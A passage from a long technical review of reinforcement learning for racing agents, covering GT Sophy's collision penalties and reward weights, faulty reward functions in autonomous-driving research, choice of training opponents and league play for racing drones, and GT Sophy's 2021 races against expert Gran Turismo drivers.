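In the worked example, a beginner with a 30 per cent chance of contact in a particular gap should stay behind. If practice reduces that chance to 10 per cent, the gap is worth 8 points and the agent should go through, although the penalty for contact is still 100. Gaps that remain dangerous even for a skilled agent still have a negative value, so an agent that improves should take more gaps but still avoid these.

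A large penalty can also prevent the agent from acquiring this skill. A beginner that learns to avoid other cars gets little practice driving beside them, so it remains likely to hit them and avoidance remains its best choice. Knox and colleagues describe the same problem for road vehicles, where an agent correctly learns that it drives too badly to be on the road and so stays still. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small collision penalty that rises to its proper value as the agent improves.

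GT Sophy's driving improved for several reasons, including larger neural networks, better learning algorithms and more varied practice. The way it received information about other cars also changed. At first, the engineers gave it up to two dozen imaginary rays, each measuring the distance to the nearest car in its path. The rays could miss a car between them, and distance alone did not show whether a car was braking. A grid of cells around the agent added the opponents' speeds, but the inputs changed abruptly whenever a car crossed from one cell to the next.

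The final version listed the cars ahead and the cars behind separately, starting with the closest in each group. An agent that cannot tell when the car in front is braking is more likely to hit it at any given distance, so it has to keep further back.

MacAlpine and colleagues also plotted the agent's value estimates for different control inputs while a rival was beside it on a straight. Moving the agent closer to the rival did not reduce its preference for driving straight on, but the estimated value dropped sharply for any input that steered into the rival. At least in this situation, the agent had learned to avoid causing a collision but not to keep away from the rival.

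### Removing the penalties

To measure the effect of the collision penalties, Wurman and colleagues trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties. Teams of four raced at Sarthe against four copies of the version of GT Sophy that competed in October 2021. The researchers averaged each team's score and number of "questionable collisions", a rough indication of how many penalties the stewards might give, over ten seven-lap races.

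The agents became notably more aggressive as the engineers removed penalties. Test drivers and stewards considered both reduced versions much too unsportsmanlike, including the one that kept the rear-end and unsporting-collision penalties. Raising only the any-collision penalty had produced a timid agent, which suggests that neither kind of penalty was enough alone. The evidence comes from one track and the collision count is approximate, but the human judgements were consistent with it.

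The complete reward still did not suit every part of a race. The start at Sarthe was especially difficult because eight cars accelerated together from a standstill and reached a tight series of bends almost at once. The engineers tried many variations of the reward function to find a policy that was acceptable to test drivers there and did not lose too many places. In the October race, GT Sophy used this policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Some of the agent's sensitivity to the situation therefore came from its engineers, who decided in advance where it would race more competitively.

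### What the weights are worth

The effect of a penalty weight on an agent's choices depends on its size relative to the rewards. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) gives a full set of weights for an agent that drives in Gran Turismo 7 using camera images. Its reward function reuses GT Sophy's racing terms. The table shows what each weight amounts to over a tenth of a second for a car travelling at 50 metres per second (180 km/h), assuming distances are in metres and times in seconds.

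| Event | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along the track | 1.0 | +5 |
| Gaining one metre on a nearby rival | 3.0 | +3 |
| Any contact with another car | 6.0 | −6 |
| Extra for a speed difference of 1 m/s | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Extra for a speed difference of 10 m/s | 0.5 | −50 |
| Cutting a corner | 10.0 | −50 |
| Touching a barrier | 20.0 | −100 |

Two further terms discourage jerky steering. The penalty for a light touch is about equal to the reward for gaining two metres on a rival, and the penalty for cutting a corner for the same length of time is roughly eight times as large. This ordering suits a sport that tolerates light contact but defines the edge of the track exactly. The barrier penalty is meant to stop agents from using a wall to change direction quickly.

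Under these weights, an agent that can pass only by barging might still gain points overall. A full pass earns 180 points before discounting, and a brief contact at a speed difference of 10 metres per second loses 56. The weights work best when the agent can find a clean way past, because it then has nothing to gain from contact.

In a later version of GT Sophy for Gran Turismo 7, Sony AI returned to modelling fault but kept a penalty that does not depend on it. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists a constant penalty for any collision and a second term that "tries to determine collision fault". The second term subtracts the square of the difference in velocity if the agent is judged to be at fault.

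### A racing drone's reward

Drone racing has a different balance of risks, because even a light collision can end the race for both pilots. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small drones to fly through a series of gates at up to 22 metres per second. At each step, the reward is

reward = progress − rotation penalty − proximity penalty + rank reward

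Progress is the reduction in distance to the next gate, in metres. The rotation penalty encourages smooth flight. The rank reward is 0.01 × (N − rank + 1)/N, where N is the number of drones, so in a race of four the leader receives 0.01 per step and the last drone 0.0025. Unlike GT Sophy's bonus, which rewards gaining ground, the rank reward favours the drones in front at every step.

The proximity penalty warns the agent before a collision happens. It applies when the nearest opponent is less than 20 centimetres away, twice the distance that counts as a collision:

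proximity penalty = (λv + 1) × exp(−7(x − 0.1)/0.1)

Here v is the drone's speed, x is the distance to the opponent in metres, and λ is the proximity weight, which the researchers set to 0.01. At 20 metres per second, a drone can earn about 0.4 points per step for progress. The penalty is 0.04 at a distance of 15 centimetres and 0.6 at 11 centimetres. It therefore stays close to zero until the last few centimetres, where it suddenly exceeds the progress reward. The penalty does not depend on which drone moved closer.

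If two drones collide, each usually receives a final penalty of 1 + λv and its run ends. In a random 10 per cent of collisions, the simulator lets the flight continue, because real drones sometimes survive a light touch and the agent should learn to recover.

The explicit penalty is only a small part of what a drone loses by crashing. At an average of 15 metres per second, the penalty is 1.15 points. The drone also loses everything it would have earned afterwards, which is about 20 points of progress with 50 steps a second and a discount factor of 0.985. Moving from last place to first would add only about 0.5 points of rank reward over the same horizon, so on rank alone, an overtaking move would not be worthwhile if its chance of causing a crash exceeded about 2 per cent. GT Sophy's practice runs continued after contact, so its engineers had to rely more on explicit penalties to discourage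 it.

Geles and colleagues then varied the proximity weight λ. For each value, they raced four trained policies in groups of four drones and measured lap times and the share of gates that the drones passed over three laps. Raising the weight made the drones fly more safely but more slowly. At the chosen weight of 0.01, the drones completed over 89 per cent of the race with competitive lap times.

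No value of λ is best for every competition. The researchers note that where only first place counts, the wins of a very fast and reckless policy may outweigh its crashes. If the scoring rewards drones for finishing consistently, a safer policy does better. The sweep shows the available trade-offs, but someone still has to decide how many crashes to accept for more speed.

### Faulty rewards for road driving

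Knox and colleagues show how badly the choice of rewards can go wrong. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten of the reward functions in detail. For nine of these, they could compare the total reward for a car that stayed parked with the total for a car that drove normally until it crashed halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher total.

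A car scores more by driving halfway and crashing than by staying parked when the reward for covering half the distance exceeds the penalty for crashing. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, half a trip earns 50, and a crash loses 40. A car that crashes halfway scores 10, while a parked car scores 0.

The researchers also calculated each reward function's break-even crash rate, at which driving and staying parked score equally, like the 17 per cent in the passing example. If a completed trip earns 100 points, a break-even rate of one crash in every 1,000 trips requires a crash penalty of almost 100,000 points. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would score at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing video game, to which road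 safety standards do not apply.

A penalty of almost 100,000 would teach an untrained agent not to move, which may be one reason designers choose much smaller ones. But unless the designer raises it, the smaller penalty stays in the reward function after the agent has learned to drive. A low penalty is less of a problem in a racing game, because light contact hurts nobody and the stewards accept some of it.

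Thirteen of the 19 publications also used rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane or not changing lanes, rather than for good outcomes. The video-game agent was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track, and its makers acknowledged that this kept it from taking the best line. GT Sophy avoids this problem because its progress reward does not depend on the car's distance from the centre line.

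Its collision penalties do overlap, which is another of the warning signs that Knox and colleagues list. Hitting the car ahead on a straight at Sarthe triggers all three penalties. Overlap makes it harder to see the total penalty for an event, although here the engineers intended to penalize clear misconduct more than an ambiguous touch.

### Tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues asked researchers on the driving projects how they had designed their reward functions. All eight groups that described their process had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at its behaviour, adjusted the terms or weights, and tried again. The weights may end up suited to the learning algorithm, training length and test situations used during tuning, and nobody would know how they work elsewhere.

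GT Sophy's engineers worked in much the same way, and they used separate weights for each track, which suggests that the results did not transfer easily. Knox and colleagues do accept trial and error when an agent's behaviour changes the designer's understanding of what the reward should measure. Some of GT Sophy's trial and error fits this description, because the engineers learned from test drivers' complaints about kinds of misconduct that the earlier penalties had missed.

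The process is also slow. According to Ma and colleagues, training a production version of GT Sophy takes about ten days on a powerful graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The reward function also doesn't fully determine the result, as Wurman and colleagues found that policies saved at different points in the same training run differed slightly. A committee narrowed down the candidates using race results, collision counts and videos, and test drivers then raced against the finalists. People therefore influenced the agent's conduct both when they chose the reward weights and when they chose the final policy.

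Later work at Sony AI tried to give designers earlier feedback. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. The participants saw 15 pairs of video clips and knew which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Everyone could see how many points their weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw an alignment score, which runs from −1 if the weights contradict all the expert's preferences to 1 if they match them all. If no pair is tied, the score is the number of matches minus contradictions, divided by the number of pairs, so weights that match 12 of the 15 preferences score 0.6.

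The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final weights. Agents from the group that saw the score landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for agents from the other group (p = 0.042). Participants who saw the score also found the task less demanding, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group. The study had only 11 participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

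Ma and colleagues found limits to such scores in Gran Turismo. They used a similar score to predict which of two reward functions would produce the better agent, and it did comfortably better than chance only when it drew on around 100 comparisons. They also took two poorly performing reward functions written by a language model and adjusted the weights until the rewards almost perfectly matched those of a successful function on a set of recorded drives. When they trained new agents, one of the adjusted functions led to better finishing places but also to more collisions. Two reward functions can agree closely on existing drives and still lead to different conduct, because training takes the agent into situations that those drives do not cover.

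Muslimani and colleagues also assumed that the eight terms in their task could express what the expert wanted, so participants only had to find the right weights. GT Sophy's engineers could not assume this, because no combination of contact, position and relative speed captures everything a steward considers when assigning blame.

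## Which opponents should the agent practise against?

Two agents with the same reward function can learn to drive very differently if they train against different opponents. GT Sophy's penalty weights set how much reward the agent lost in a collision, but it had to learn from experience how likely a collision was in a given gap, and that depended on how the other cars in its training races behaved. Its opponent population, the set of other agents it met during training, therefore mattered as much as the weights.

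The usual choice in game-playing research is self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. The opponents improve as the learner does, and nobody has to build them separately. But Wurman and colleagues found plain self-play inadequate for racing against people.

### Why copies were poor practice for humans

Racing copies of itself did not prepare GT Sophy for a human who brakes slightly early for a corner. As an illustration, suppose two cars slow from 80 to 30 metres per second at the same rate, with the second car 12 metres behind the first. If both brake at the same point on the track, the gap shrinks to 4.5 metres. If the driver in front brakes a tenth of a second earlier and the follower brakes at its usual point, the gap shrinks by another 5 metres and the cars touch. An agent that has raced only copies of itself has never encountered this, so it has no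 reason to give a 12-metre gap a low value.

Wurman and colleagues saw the same problem at the start of races at Sarthe. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through the first bends fairly smoothly, but when human drivers were also racing, the start was always chaotic and the cars bumped into each other.

Unfamiliar opponents can also make an agent timid. According to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022), human testers found that some agents moved aside if a car lunged at them from a safe distance, a tactic no AI opponent had used in training.

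A similar gap contributed to GT Sophy losing a place in its first public race, in July 2021. On the last lap at Sarthe, the expert driver Tomoaki Yamanaka attacked one of the GT Sophy cars on a straight, and the agent braked and let him through. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes this partly to the training opponents, which could not catch up once they had fallen behind, so the agent had hardly any experience of a rival trying to pass it. The engineers had introduced the combined collision penalties by then, so a better reward function had not been enough to remove the timidity.

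GT Sophy also drove too slowly when a rival was too far ahead to pose a danger. Its training data had few situations with a car 30 to 75 metres in front, and it relied too much on an input that showed only whether a car was within 75 metres. The engineers removed that input and added practice at these distances. They also trained a series of better opponents, checked that they behaved well, and added a test for agents that, like this one, braked under pressure.

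### The exposure problem

An agent can practise some skills only if its opponents put it in the right position. For example, a racing car close behind another meets less air resistance, so on a long straight it can build up speed and then pull out to pass. The agent may get the chance to practise this slipstream pass a few times in a race or not at all. If the car in front always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human driver can block it by driving on the left.

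An agent cannot reach certain situations without the "cooperation" of its opponents, which Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem. This affects learning restraint as well as attack. An agent cannot learn when to hold its line against a lunge if no rival lunges, or when to back out of a pass if every rival gives way.

The engineers addressed this with mixed-scenario training. In the general scenarios, the agent started with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby and drove for 150 seconds. The program varied the cars' starting positions and speeds, the distances between them and the opponents' policies. A retired competitive Gran Turismo driver then helped the team choose a few situations on each track that were likely to decide a race, and the engineers built shorter exercises around them. At Sarthe, these were the eight-car start, the slipstream pass and the final bends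 in light traffic.

In some slipstream exercises, a simple controller kept the opponent on a chosen path, such as the left side of the track, so the agent had to learn to pass on both sides. Other exercises used more defensive opponents. If the agent lost control during a test race, the program saved the moment just before and started further practice from there.

GT Sophy practised all of these scenarios throughout training, because it could lose a skill it stopped practising. It learned from random samples of a store of past experience. Some samples contained too little of one situation, so a skill could fade between one round of training and the next. The engineers divided the store into eight to ten tables, one for each skill or group of scenarios, and drew a fixed share of every training batch from each. In team races, both the special scenarios and the separate tables improved the agent's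 results.

Even basic overtaking benefits from practice against other cars. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025) trained agents for small-scale racing cars. The agent trained against opponents had an overtaking rate of 87 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for an agent trained only to race.

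### Three populations of opponents

MacAlpine and colleagues tested the effect of the opponent population directly. They trained five agents from scratch against each of three populations:

- the game's built-in AI, which is relatively slow
- earlier agents that tended to cause accidents
- the mixture used for the October 2021 version of GT Sophy, which combined the built-in AI with well-behaved earlier agents

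Teams of four then raced at Sarthe against four copies of the October agent. The eight finishing positions were worth 39 points in total, so a score of 19.5 was a tie. As in the experiment on collision penalties, the researchers also counted questionable collisions.

The agents trained only against the built-in AI had middling scores and caused many collisions, because their opponents had behaved too uniformly to prepare them for other kinds of driver. The agents trained against accident-prone opponents kept away from other cars and were not very competitive, which MacAlpine and colleagues describe as a kind of "learned helplessness". The agents trained on the mixture did best on both measures.

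Practice against bullies produced timid agents because it made contact more likely. In the earlier example, where a pass earned 20 points and contact lost 100, an agent should attack only if it expects the chance of contact to be below about 17 per cent. Even with the same penalty weights, agents can learn different habits from different opponents. Among reckless drivers, the chance of contact is high near any car, so the agent learns to stay away. When drivers are predictable, the chance is low, and the agent learns to go through gaps that a less predictable driver may close.

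The comparison somewhat favoured the mixture, because the October agent had trained against it too, so the agents in the third group were racing the sort of driver they had prepared for. The experiment also covered only one track. It is still good evidence that training against the wrong opponents can produce either kind of failure, and the engineers took the problem seriously enough to choose GT Sophy's opponents by hand.

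### League play in drone racing

League play partly automates the choice of opponents by training the agent against a mixture of its own past versions and other, differently trained agents. Geles and colleagues used it to train racing drones in four-drone races, with one learner and three opponents.

Before league training began, the researchers built a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four came from drones that had trained alone to fly the fastest lap and could not perceive other drones. The other 16 were copies saved at various stages of training from four drones that had trained together, each with its own neural networks.

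The learner then started with an easier version of the task, with gates twice their normal size and invisible opponents that it could fly through. As it improved, the gates shrank and the opponents became visible and solid.

Throughout training, the program saved a copy of the learner every 100 iterations, which gave about 55 copies by the end. It drew opponents from these copies with a probability of 75 per cent and from the fixed pool otherwise. If there were K saved copies, numbered from oldest to newest, the chance of choosing copy k was

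P(k) = k^0.9 / (1^0.9 + 2^0.9 + … + K^0.9)

With 55 copies, the newest is about 37 times as likely to be chosen as the oldest, and the newer half makes up roughly three quarters of the opponents. The learner therefore plays mostly against strong opponents, but it still meets the older ones often enough to retain what it learned against them.

The researchers compared league play with other training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. They mixed four policies from each method into 1,000 different line-ups and raced each line-up from 64 arrangements of starting positions. Race completion is the share of the three laps that a drone flies before it crashes.

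| Training method | Average lap time | Race completion |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, for speed | 4.93 s | Most races unfinished |
| Four drones learning together | 5.02 s | Better, but fragile against unfamiliar rivals |
| Past versions of itself only | 5.06 s | About 80 per cent |
| League play | 4.96 s | Highest |

Drones trained through league play were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than drones trained for speed alone. The speed-trained drones still finished first most often, because they were fastest when they survived. Whichever opponents the drones had trained against, most crashes were collisions with other drones rather than with gates or walls.

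These line-ups included the kinds of policy that the league-trained drones had practised against, which gave those drones an advantage over ones that had practised only against their own past versions. The advantage is realistic if the real opponents are similar, but it doesn't show how the drones would cope with an entirely new kind of opponent.

### Familiar partners

The drones that had trained together almost always avoided each other. They had learned compatible racing lines, so each drone left space where its partners usually flew. But when Geles and colleagues raced each policy against copies of itself, race completion dropped to about 60 per cent.

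The drones had in effect developed a convention that only they shared, like Hawk-Dove players who have all learned the same arrival rule. A low collision rate among agents that trained together can therefore be misleading, because the agents may have learned how their particular partners behave rather than how to share space in general.

Geles and colleagues ran the same kind of test, in which every drone flew the same policy, for all their methods and with one to eight drones. On average across these field sizes, league-trained drones crashed in 23.30 per cent of cases, and drones that had trained alone crashed in 77.99 per cent. When four drones that had trained alone raced together, the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85 per cent, because they all chose the same line.

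That comparison overstates how much the choice of opponents helped, because the drones that had trained alone had no information about other drones. The fairer comparison is with drones that had trained only against their own past versions. With four drones, both methods had completion rates of about 90 per cent. League play did better in races with more drones, although its completion rate fell to 56 per cent with eight, twice as many as in training.

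Geles and colleagues think this advantage came from meeting varied opponents, including the four reckless policies trained only for speed. If the program drew evenly from the fixed pool, these made up only 5 per cent of the learner's opponents. Meeting a few dangerous rivals may teach an agent to recognise and avoid them, but GT Sophy's experiment suggests that an agent trained in a population full of such rivals learns to keep away from all opponents.

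Training against varied opponents did not help if the agent could not interpret its observations. When the researchers replaced the part of the network that handles a changing number of rivals with a simple fixed list, the drones performed worse than drones that had trained alone, and they crashed into gates more often than into each other.

### Two drones that learned only to win

A simpler approach is to train two rivals together and reward them mainly for beating each other. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) gave a drone 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, 50 for finishing a lap first, and nothing for progress between gates. The drone lost 2 points for a crash that ended the flight, and smaller penalties discouraged contact and jerky flying.

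The researchers raced the better of the two drones against three alternatives in simulation, on two tracks with and without obstacles. Two of the alternatives had trained alone, one with a progress reward and the other with the sparse reward. The third had trained with a rival, a progress reward and an overtaking bonus similar to GT Sophy's. The drone that had learned only to win beat them in 91.17 per cent of races on average.

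The drone also adjusted its risk to its opponent. Against a competitive rival it averaged 5.9 metres per second and reached 9.9, but after the rival had crashed it averaged 5.3 and reached only 8.7. Nobody had programmed this change. With the rival out of the race, the drone was certain of the bonuses as long as it stayed in the air, so speed was no longer worth the risk. This is ordinary caution, since the drone gave up nothing for another racer, but it shows that a policy with constant reward weights can still vary how much risk it takes.

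Competition can teach an agent to respond to its opponent without teaching it to treat that opponent fairly. The drones, for example, also learned to block. In one real flight, the leader swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The reward function did not discourage this, because it penalised a drone for its own crash but not for causing another drone to crash.

The drone that had learned only to win had trouble with an opponent that behaved unlike its training partner. This opponent, trained with the overtaking bonus, flew erratically outside the simulator and consistently lost to the other drones. Yet all three real races between the two ended in draws. The drone that had learned only to win crashed twice when it had a clear lead and once when both rushed for a gate at the start. A weaker opponent can be more dangerous to an agent than a strong one if its mistakes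 are unfamiliar, as with the human who brakes early.

### When variety does not help

Training against a wider range of opponents takes time away from practice against the strongest ones, and several studies from 2026 found that plain self-play did as well or better. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained drones for a chase in which one tries to keep the other in view. With the same amount of practice, drones that always faced the latest version of their opponent had the best average results in both roles, ahead of drones that faced randomly chosen past opponents or past opponents that had often beaten them.

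The comparison, which used only two training runs per method, also revealed a weakness of self-play. Tang and colleagues saved an evader after 10,000 updates and tested the pursuer against it at several stages of training. In the first run, the pursuer kept this evader in view 73 per cent of the time at 10,000 updates, but only 54 per cent by the end of training. In the second run, the figure fell from 71 to 43 per cent. The pursuer had partly forgotten how to deal with an older opponent while it adapted to newer ones.

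*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports a similar but smaller difference for a card game. Agents trained against their current version won 43.5 per cent of games against the hardest of three scripted players, compared with 40.6 per cent for agents trained against saved versions. The training budget was limited, and the paper suggests that varied opponents might help more over a longer run.

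Another card-game study found that the best practice opponents depend on whom the agent will face later. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) varied how often agents for the game Exploding Kittens practised against fixed outside opponents instead of copies of themselves. Agents trained with the method that kept the outside opponents got the best results against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models, but they finished 17.7th on average in a playoff among 20 trained agents.

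Ananda Kumar also found cycles in which agent A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. These occurred in 15 per cent of the groups of three drawn from the 20 best agents, so even a large tournament may not identify one agent that is best against everyone.

These results are compatible with the racing experiments. The card-playing agents and chasing drones had to outplay other programs, and none of the tests measured whether an opponent would consider their conduct fair. GT Sophy had to race people who would make mistakes it had never made, and stewards would penalise it for running into them. For that purpose, it is reasonable to accept slightly weaker performance against copies of itself if opponents then surprise it less often.

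### What artificial opponents cannot supply

A designer can add only the kinds of variety that somebody has thought of. The 20 policies in the drone league differed in how and for how long they had trained, but each was trained to maximise a racing reward. A person may also brake out of nervousness, defend a place out of pride or attack because of something that happened two laps earlier. Adding artificial opponents cannot guarantee that an agent will meet such behaviour, and adding more of the same kind may not make it much more likely.

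A gap in the range of training opponents can be harmless or even welcome. GT Sophy perceives cars behind it as clearly as cars in front, while human players have to use mirrors or change their view. Its training opponents all had full visibility too, so, as Wurman and colleagues note, it never learned to take advantage of human blind spots. It might have learned to do so against opponents with a more realistic view, and the engineers would then have needed another penalty to stop it.

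Geles and colleagues suggest adding models of human behaviour to the league, and other researchers use recorded human driving to keep their agents close to human behaviour. GT Sophy's engineers relied on human test drivers, who could recognise that a behaviour was missing as soon as they did something that should have triggered it. The drivers' reports helped the engineers decide which policies to race and what to change before training new ones, but the agents practised only against other programs.

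## How did trained racers behave against expert humans?

Drivers at Polyphony Digital tested GT Sophy in traffic until the summer of 2021. That year it raced against a team of championship drivers for the first time, at the company's headquarters in Tokyo, with stewards ready to penalise either side. The humans won the first event on 2 July by 86 points to 70. GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104 to 52.

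### The two events

Each event had three races, in which four copies of GT Sophy competed against the same four drivers: Takuma Miyazono, Tomoaki Yamanaka, Ryota Kokubun and Shotaro Ryu. Wurman and colleagues describe them as among the world's best, although pandemic travel restrictions limited the choice to players in Japan. According to *Race Together*, Gran Turismo's official event page, the drivers raced four laps at Dragon Trail Seaside in a road car, six at Lago Maggiore in a GT racing car, and seven at Sarthe in a prototype that can exceed 300 km/h. Finishers from first to eighth earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, with double points at Sarthe.

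GT Sophy was already faster than people on an empty track. In time trials a few days before the July event, three other leading drivers tried to beat its laps while watching a "ghost" image of its car. Emily Jones was 1.5 seconds slower at Seaside, Valerio Gallo 0.2 seconds slower at Maggiore and Igor Fraga 1.8 seconds slower at Sarthe.

| Points | GT Sophy, July | Humans, July | GT Sophy, October | Humans, October |
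|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore together | 40 | 38 | 54 | 24 |
| Sarthe | 30 | 48 | 50 | 28 |
| Total | 70 | 86 | 104 | 52 |

GT Sophy led narrowly in the July event until the race at Sarthe, where the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh. The humans won the event, and would have won even if Sarthe had not counted double.

The penalties don't show the same reversal as the scores. MacAlpine and colleagues report that in July the stewards gave GT Sophy two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans one collision penalty. In October, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe alone, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings there. Both teams also received several smaller penalties for leaving the track. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they provide no evidence that GT Sophy won the rematch by avoiding collision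 penalties.

### Was the July agent too aggressive or too timid?

In Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*, Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, said the agent lost in July because it was "not aggressive enough", although the team had been told it was too aggressive. Jalopnik's *Sony Trained An AI To Be So Good At Gran Turismo* gave the opposite explanation, blaming the defeat on bad sportsmanship.

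In *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)* (2022), MIT Technology Review called penalties a key reason for GT Sophy's loss. Miyazono told the magazine that GT Sophy entered corners so aggressively that it pushed human drivers off the track a few times. The drivers had to hold back in the turns to avoid this.

Sony AI identified three problems in its analysis of the Sarthe race, none of them a collision. One car spun off by itself. The other two were the hesitation described earlier. GT Sophy drove too slowly behind distant rivals, and it braked when Yamanaka attacked on the last lap. Its best-placed car spent most of the race about a second behind the second-placed human, although it had qualified nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans' best lap. At that pace it should have caught up within a lap or so.

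Timidity therefore explains the lost points better than aggression does. GT Sophy must have lost some time to the penalties too, but none of these accounts estimates how much. Some of the comments about aggression refer to an earlier version, which crashed into test drivers shortly before the event and never raced in public.

Miyazono's complaint, however, is about the race itself. It is compatible with Sony AI's analysis because the two describe different situations. GT Sophy could be aggressive when it entered a corner with another car and timid when a rival attacked it on a straight. Making it more or less aggressive everywhere would have reduced one fault and made the other worse.

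### What changed in 111 days

The engineers had 111 days between the events, and they changed nearly every part of the system:

- **Network:** In July, GT Sophy used one policy when it was alone and a more cautious one in traffic. The car that spun at Sarthe had switched between them in the middle of a corner, at a speed and position the second policy couldn't handle. The October version used a single policy, with four hidden layers instead of two.
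- **Inputs, practice and opponents:** The engineers removed the misleading input, added practice behind distant cars and trained better opponents, as described earlier. They also spent less of the training on driving alone.
- **Learning:** They made small changes to the rewards and retuned the algorithm. For example, it now counted seven steps of actual reward, instead of five, before relying on its own estimate of the rest.
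- **Tests:** They checked candidate policies for unnecessary slowing as well as for braking under attack, and raced the agent against top drivers every week or two.

The race results can't show how much each change made to GT Sophy after July contributed, because it never raced the human team with only one of them in place. MIT Technology Review concluded that the decisive difference was "etiquette", meaning the ability to judge when to press and when to yield. But GT Sophy already had its combined collision penalties in July, and most of the later changes made it faster or steadier near other cars.

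The evidence that GT Sophy's conduct improved is stronger than the evidence that better conduct won it the races. Miyazono said that when GT Sophy entered a corner side by side with another car in October, it left the other car "just enough space". At Seaside, two GT Sophy cars ran within inches of each other without incident.

Speed clearly mattered as well. Wurman and colleagues' charts of the October races show that the humans could not catch GT Sophy once it had a small lead. Even at Maggiore, where the gap in the time trial was only 0.2 seconds, GT Sophy's average lap was about as fast as the best recorded human lap.

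A much faster driver also loses less by abandoning a doubtful pass, because another chance will probably come a few corners later. Against an equally fast opponent, another chance may not come, and these races provide little evidence of how GT Sophy would behave then.

### How the engineers chose the policies

The engineers chose the agents that raced in October by saving thousands of policies and narrowing them down in stages.

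Each saved policy first raced against other agents, and a program scored it on lap time, collisions and leaving the track. The program discarded a policy if another was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining policies then went through a fixed set of speed and tactics tests, and the engineers combined the scores in a ranked spreadsheet.

A committee reviewed the rankings, graphs and videos, and picked a small group of policies that seemed competitive and well behaved. Those policies raced each other in a round-robin tournament scored like the real event. The committee chose finalists that seemed likely to beat the humans with few penalties. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital then raced against the finalists, and the drivers' opinions counted in the final choice.

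With thousands of policies to choose from, a committee may find a well-behaved one even if training rarely produces one. Elia Kaufmann, a robotics researcher at the University of Zurich who did not work on GT Sophy, told MIT Technology Review that people still judged which behaviour counted as good etiquette.

At Sarthe, GT Sophy used a milder policy for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a more competitive one. While still using the milder policy, the GT Sophy car in first place collided with a human driver in the first chicane, a tight sequence of bends, and slid off the track. It dropped to last place but recovered to win the race.

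Immediately after the official race, the same drivers held a friendly rematch in which GT Sophy used the starting policy throughout. Wurman and colleagues report similar results, so the agent did not seem to need to switch policies after the start to be competitive. But this was one informal race, and the two policies differed only slightly, so the result is weak evidence of how a much milder policy would have done.

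### Did GT Sophy's restraint depend on the situation?

In the clearest example of restraint, from the October event, a car called Sophy Verte tried to pass a rival on the outside, pulled back to avoid a possible collision, and later passed cleanly. Pulling back and then trying again shows that the agent neither always pressed nor always yielded.

GT Sophy could also hold its position. At Sarthe in October, the GT Sophy car that had dropped to last place caught Yamanaka on the fourth lap and passed him for the lead, almost exactly where he had overtaken GT Sophy in July. This time, the agent did not brake when the two cars came nearly wheel to wheel.

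In another example, from July, two human drivers protected the inside of a corner at Maggiore. Two GT Sophy cars passed them on different lines, neither of which was the line the agent took when alone. This shows that its driving depended on the positions of other cars, but passing a defender takes skill and need not involve restraint.

These examples are all single incidents that Sony AI's researchers chose to present. The abandoned pass also doesn't show whether GT Sophy backed off because the rival deserved room or only because contact was likely.

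The earlier plot of the agent's value estimates when it was beside a rival shows that the agent could distinguish being close to a car from being about to hit it, but the plot leaves the same question open.

That is necessary for racing without timidity, but it doesn't show that the agent learned who had a right to the space. A more informative plot would compare two attacks into the same corner, one with the agent's front axle beside the rival's mirror and one with its nose only level with the rival's rear wheel. If the chance of contact were similar in both and the agent still tended to yield in the second, that would be evidence it had learned something about the norm.

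GT Sophy also seems to have ignored parts of the situation. Wurman and colleagues acknowledge that it took the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes so early that the rival could use its slipstream to pass it back. It also tried to pass opponents who were about to serve a penalty, when a human driver might wait for the penalty to slow them down and then pass easily.

Neither habit is aggressive in the sense used here, as long as the pass leaves the rival enough room. Both are poor strategy, and an agent that can't postpone a pass for its own benefit uses less context than an experienced driver would. The penalty example is fairly simple to explain, because the published list of the agent's inputs includes nothing about penalties that other cars have yet to serve. Even with that information, the agent would have had little reason to wait if the penalty zone was much more than ten seconds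 away.

GT Sophy also reacted quickly, which may have made close racing safer. It needed 23 to 30 milliseconds to respond to new information, compared with the 200 to 250 milliseconds often quoted for professional athletes. When the researchers retrained it with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, it still set superhuman lap times at Maggiore. But it was alone on the track, so the experiment didn't test whether a slower-reacting agent could race as close to other cars without hitting them.

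### Racing a champion drone pilot

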